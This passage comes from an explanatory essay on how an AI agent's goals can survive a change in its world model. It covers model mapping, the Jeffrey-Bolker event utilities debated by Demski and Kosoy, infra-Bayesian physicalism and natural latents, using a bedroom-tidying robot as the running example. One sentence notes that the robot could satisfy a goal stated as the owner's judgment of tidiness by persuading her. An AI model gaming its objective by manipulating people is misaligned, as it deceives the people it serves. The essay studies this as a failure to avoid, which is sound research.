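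If the goal had been to stand in the third of the four cells, the same map would make the fourth new cell worth 1 and the middle one 0.496, so the agent would go to the fourth. The old third cell was both one step from the right end and two steps from the left end. In the longer corridor those descriptions refer to different cells, and nothing in the old model shows which one the programmer meant. De Blanc's claim that translating to the new model and back nearly recovers the original information is true of the ends, but an agent that starts in the new middle cell has only a 0.276 chance of returning to it and is more likely to land in one of its neighbours.

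Some cases have no unique best map between the old model and the new one, even with a perfect search. Suppose an agent wants a coin in a sealed box to show heads, and it can turn the box over but never look inside. Its old model has two states, heads and tails, and its new model has two states, 1 and 2. In both models, turning the box over switches the state. Matching heads with either 1 or 2 reproduces every prediction exactly, so both maps have zero mismatch, but they give the agent opposite goals. The names of the states can't be used to choose between the maps, because de Blanc requires the map to depend only on the structure of the models.

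De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models. It also assumes that sensors and actions stay the same, and it doesn't cover continuous models or time steps of different lengths. A specifier could still compare several maps that fit well, as with several partitions, and let the robot act only where they agree. The maps would agree about the right end of the corridor but not about the coin.

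### Complete worlds, events and macroscopic terms

The goal needs translating only if it is a function of states that the new model discards. Abram Demski questions the assumption that goals are defined this way in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020). He describes a view he calls *reductive utility*, in which a utility function computes a number from a complete physical description of the world. If the agent cares about beauty and the world consists of quarks, the function has to detect beauty from a description of the quarks.

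Demski prefers a framework due to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which utility attaches to events such as "the bedroom is tidy". An event need not be a set of complete worlds, and there may be no complete worlds at all, since one can always add detail to a description. Tables and quarks then have equal standing, because the agent infers both from experience. The main constraint is that the utility of an event must be the average of the utilities of its parts. For two events X and Y that cannot both happen,

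$$U(X \text{ or } Y) = \frac{P(X)\,U(X) + P(Y)\,U(Y)}{P(X)+P(Y)} .$$

Suppose a tidy bedroom is worth 9, and the robot then learns to distinguish tidy rooms with folded shirts (probability 0.3) from tidy rooms with crumpled ones (probability 0.1). Values of 10 and 6 satisfy the rule, since their probability-weighted average is (0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 6)/0.4 = 9. Values of 8 and 12 also satisfy it, but they would lead the robot to crumple the shirts. The rule preserves the robot's old valuation but doesn't determine how to value the new distinctions.

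Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher on the theory of agents, raised a more general form of this objection. She agreed that changing ontologies are a real problem, but thought the Jeffrey-Bolker framework offers at best a hint of a solution. A full solution would have to specify what language the events are in and how observations change their values. She proposed keeping the utility function but defining it in macroscopic terms. The agent would bring in microscopic physics only when it learns a finer model of how macroscopic things behave. If the agent cares about people, its utility function includes a model of what a person is, with many adjustable parameters and perhaps a fuzzy boundary.

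Under Kosoy's approach, the robot with the four-ball box would value the number of balls on the left as before and use its knowledge of the compartments only to predict where the balls will go.

Demski objected that an agent that leaves open how the microscopic world works might fear that any unusual experiment could destroy what it values. Kosoy answered that such an agent considers only refinements of its macroscopic beliefs, not every microscopic possibility. Demski also doubted that human values belong to one macroscopic vocabulary, because people move between ways of talking, such as an economist's account of individual welfare and a hippie's account of good and bad energy, and reconciling them may take endless philosophical work. Kosoy thought this confuses the theory of ideal agents with the question of how people's preferences change over time. In Kosoy's view, the theory need not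 reconcile such accounts, and an AI can learn how the preferences actually change.

They also disagreed about whether a utility function must be computable. In Demski's example, pressing a button on any day is worth 10 and never pressing it is worth −10. No program can compute this value for every complete history, because no finite number of days without a press shows that the agent will never press the button. An agent that values events needs only a probability that it will eventually press the button, which it updates each day. Kosoy saw little reason to want such utilities, and pointed out that under some computable probability distributions, the chance of an eventual press is not computable either.

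Kosoy's proposal is the easier one to apply to an objective about tidiness, since "clothes in the drawer" can keep its meaning while the robot learns about fibres and molecules. It works only if the better model refines the macroscopic one. A model without souls doesn't refine a vocabulary of souls, so Tegmark's example remains unsolved. Whoever chooses the macroscopic vocabulary also still faces Demski's second difficulty.

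Kosoy pointed to *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a framework in which goals are always stated in the same terms. An agent's reward depends on which computations are running somewhere in the universe. A calculator working out 7 × 9 runs a computation, and on this view so does a brain having an experience. According to *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), all agents of this kind have reward functions over the same domain, whatever physics they believe in, so one can say exactly when two of them have the same goal. In the original theory, an agent could never rule out that more computations were running than it knew of, which was awkward for any goal of preventing something. The 2025 version removes this restriction. But someone who wants a tidy bedroom still has to find a computation that corresponds to one. An obvious candidate is the owner's brain judging that the room is tidy,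 and the robot could produce that judgment by persuading her.

### Variables that any good model must contain

All these proposals would be easier to use if some concepts were certain to reappear in every adequate model. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when that happens. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different *latent* variables, which are variables that the agents infer and do not observe. A variable Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

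- *Mediation*: X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known, so Λ accounts for everything that connects them.
- *Redundancy*: either part alone is enough to determine Λ.

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a fixed container. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to measure the temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed state of one chunk gives practically no further information about a distant chunk.

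If the first agent's variable Λ is a natural latent, and the second agent's variable M also mediates between X₁ and X₂, then Λ must be a function of M. The proof of the exact case starts from redundancy, which means that Λ equals some function of X₁ and also some function of X₂. Once M is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so these two functions are independent too. But they are always equal, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so Λ is constant once M is known.

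The converse also holds among variables that mediate. The second agent might use X₁ as its variable M, since X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known, or it might use X₂. A variable that is a function of every possible M must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The theorem tolerates small errors. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch usually has the same majority, so seeing it leaves on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority. The theorem then guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first majority.

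The guarantee requires the two agents to agree on how to divide the observations into parts and on what to predict about them. The second agent's variable must also explain the whole connection between the parts. Finally, a natural latent must exist, which in the exact case requires some feature that both parts always share. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell note that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which variables.

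### Does disorder qualify?

For thermodynamic entropy at equilibrium, the answer is roughly yes. In a fixed amount of gas of known composition in a fixed container, entropy rises with temperature, so each determines the other, and entropy has the same status as temperature. Away from equilibrium, the chunks have different temperatures, and no single chunk determines the entropy of the whole. Temperature also doesn't indicate whether the two kinds of argon have mixed.

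Untidiness is a harder case. Suppose a bedroom's owner tidies up in half of all weeks, leaving the floor clear. In the other weeks, the half of the floor by the door and the half by the window each have one, two or three garments on them, with equal probability and independently. Whether she tidied that week is then a natural latent, because either half of the floor reveals it, and once it is known, neither half gives any further information about the other.

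The total number of garments isn't a natural latent, because seeing one half leaves log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits of uncertainty about it in an untidy week and none in a tidy one, or 0.79 bits on average. A new model that still records both counts can add them up, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the model's explanation of the room includes the total. The theorem guarantees a variable for whether the owner tidied, but the specifier wanted a measure of how much is on the floor.

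The robot's own work can undo even this guarantee. If it clears the half by the door every week, that half is always empty, so observing it leaves a full bit of uncertainty about whether the owner tidied. As with macrostates derived from a room's dynamics, the specifier has to fix the variable before the robot starts.

The theory tends to pick out features that last. In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, one component of the state stays the same over some period while the rest is thoroughly shuffled. The lasting component is approximately a natural latent between the state at the start and the state at the end. Picking out lasting features suits an objective of avoiding permanent damage better than one of keeping a sock drawer in order. The same is true of grouping states by how quickly they change into each other.

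A person's sorting rule may be a better candidate than the amount of mess. If Ann keeps like things together in both the kitchen and the bathroom, an observer can infer her rule from either room, and the rule explains why the two rooms are alike. People who sort differently from one day to the next would not have such a rule.

### Agents that agree only roughly

The 2025 theorem allows small errors in the two conditions but assumes that both agents make identical predictions. Real systems trained on different data would not meet this assumption, which Wentworth and Lorell had already called a potential weakness in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024). Two agents' predictions can be close by a standard measure while their natural latents differ. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, an update of 50 bits turns one agent's distribution into the other's.

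Readers disputed how much this matters. One argued that a small amount of evidence should sometimes change which concepts an agent uses, as when a single experiment decides between two theories of the brain. Someone in the comments on the post also doubted that agents trained on somewhat different data would differ in the way the example requires. Someone specifying an objective can't rely on that doubt, because an AI's model often changes when a few decisive observations lead it to explain everything else differently.

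A related problem is how to find natural latents in data. One can test for a looser, *stochastic* version of the definition by looking for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. The post *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* claimed to prove that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a stricter one also exists, with a comparable error. A step in the proof turned out to be invalid, and a new proof followed in August 2026. If the new proof holds, people could search data with the easier test and then compute the stricter variable from what they find.

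Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation*, which Demski introduced to a wider audience in *Condensation* (2025), deals with many variables at once. It links each latent variable to the particular observations it helps explain, and addresses when two agents who organise their models efficiently will end up with corresponding concepts. If objects fall into clusters within larger groups, for instance, an efficient model has one variable for each cluster's centre and another for each group's centre.

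*Condensation and Relevance* explains that both theories assume the agents already share a few given variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments, and derive shared abstract concepts from them. For an objective about disorder, choosing these variables is much the same as specifying the observer. Two robots that share a ceiling camera may both develop the concept "clothes on the floor" without either developing a concept of whose clothes they are.

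Wentworth and Lorell point to signs that concepts converge in practice. Small children learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must already have picked out its likely meanings. Researchers find human-interpretable concepts inside neural networks. Others have merged separate networks, and Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that different networks largely arrive at similar internal representations. This evidence makes shared concepts more plausible, but similar representations need not satisfy mediation and redundancy, and they need not include a concept of tidiness, which even people who live together disagree about. A direct test for a household robot would take the old model's variable for a tidy room, check both conditions on recordings of rooms, and then measure how much uncertainty about that variable remains given the new model's variables.
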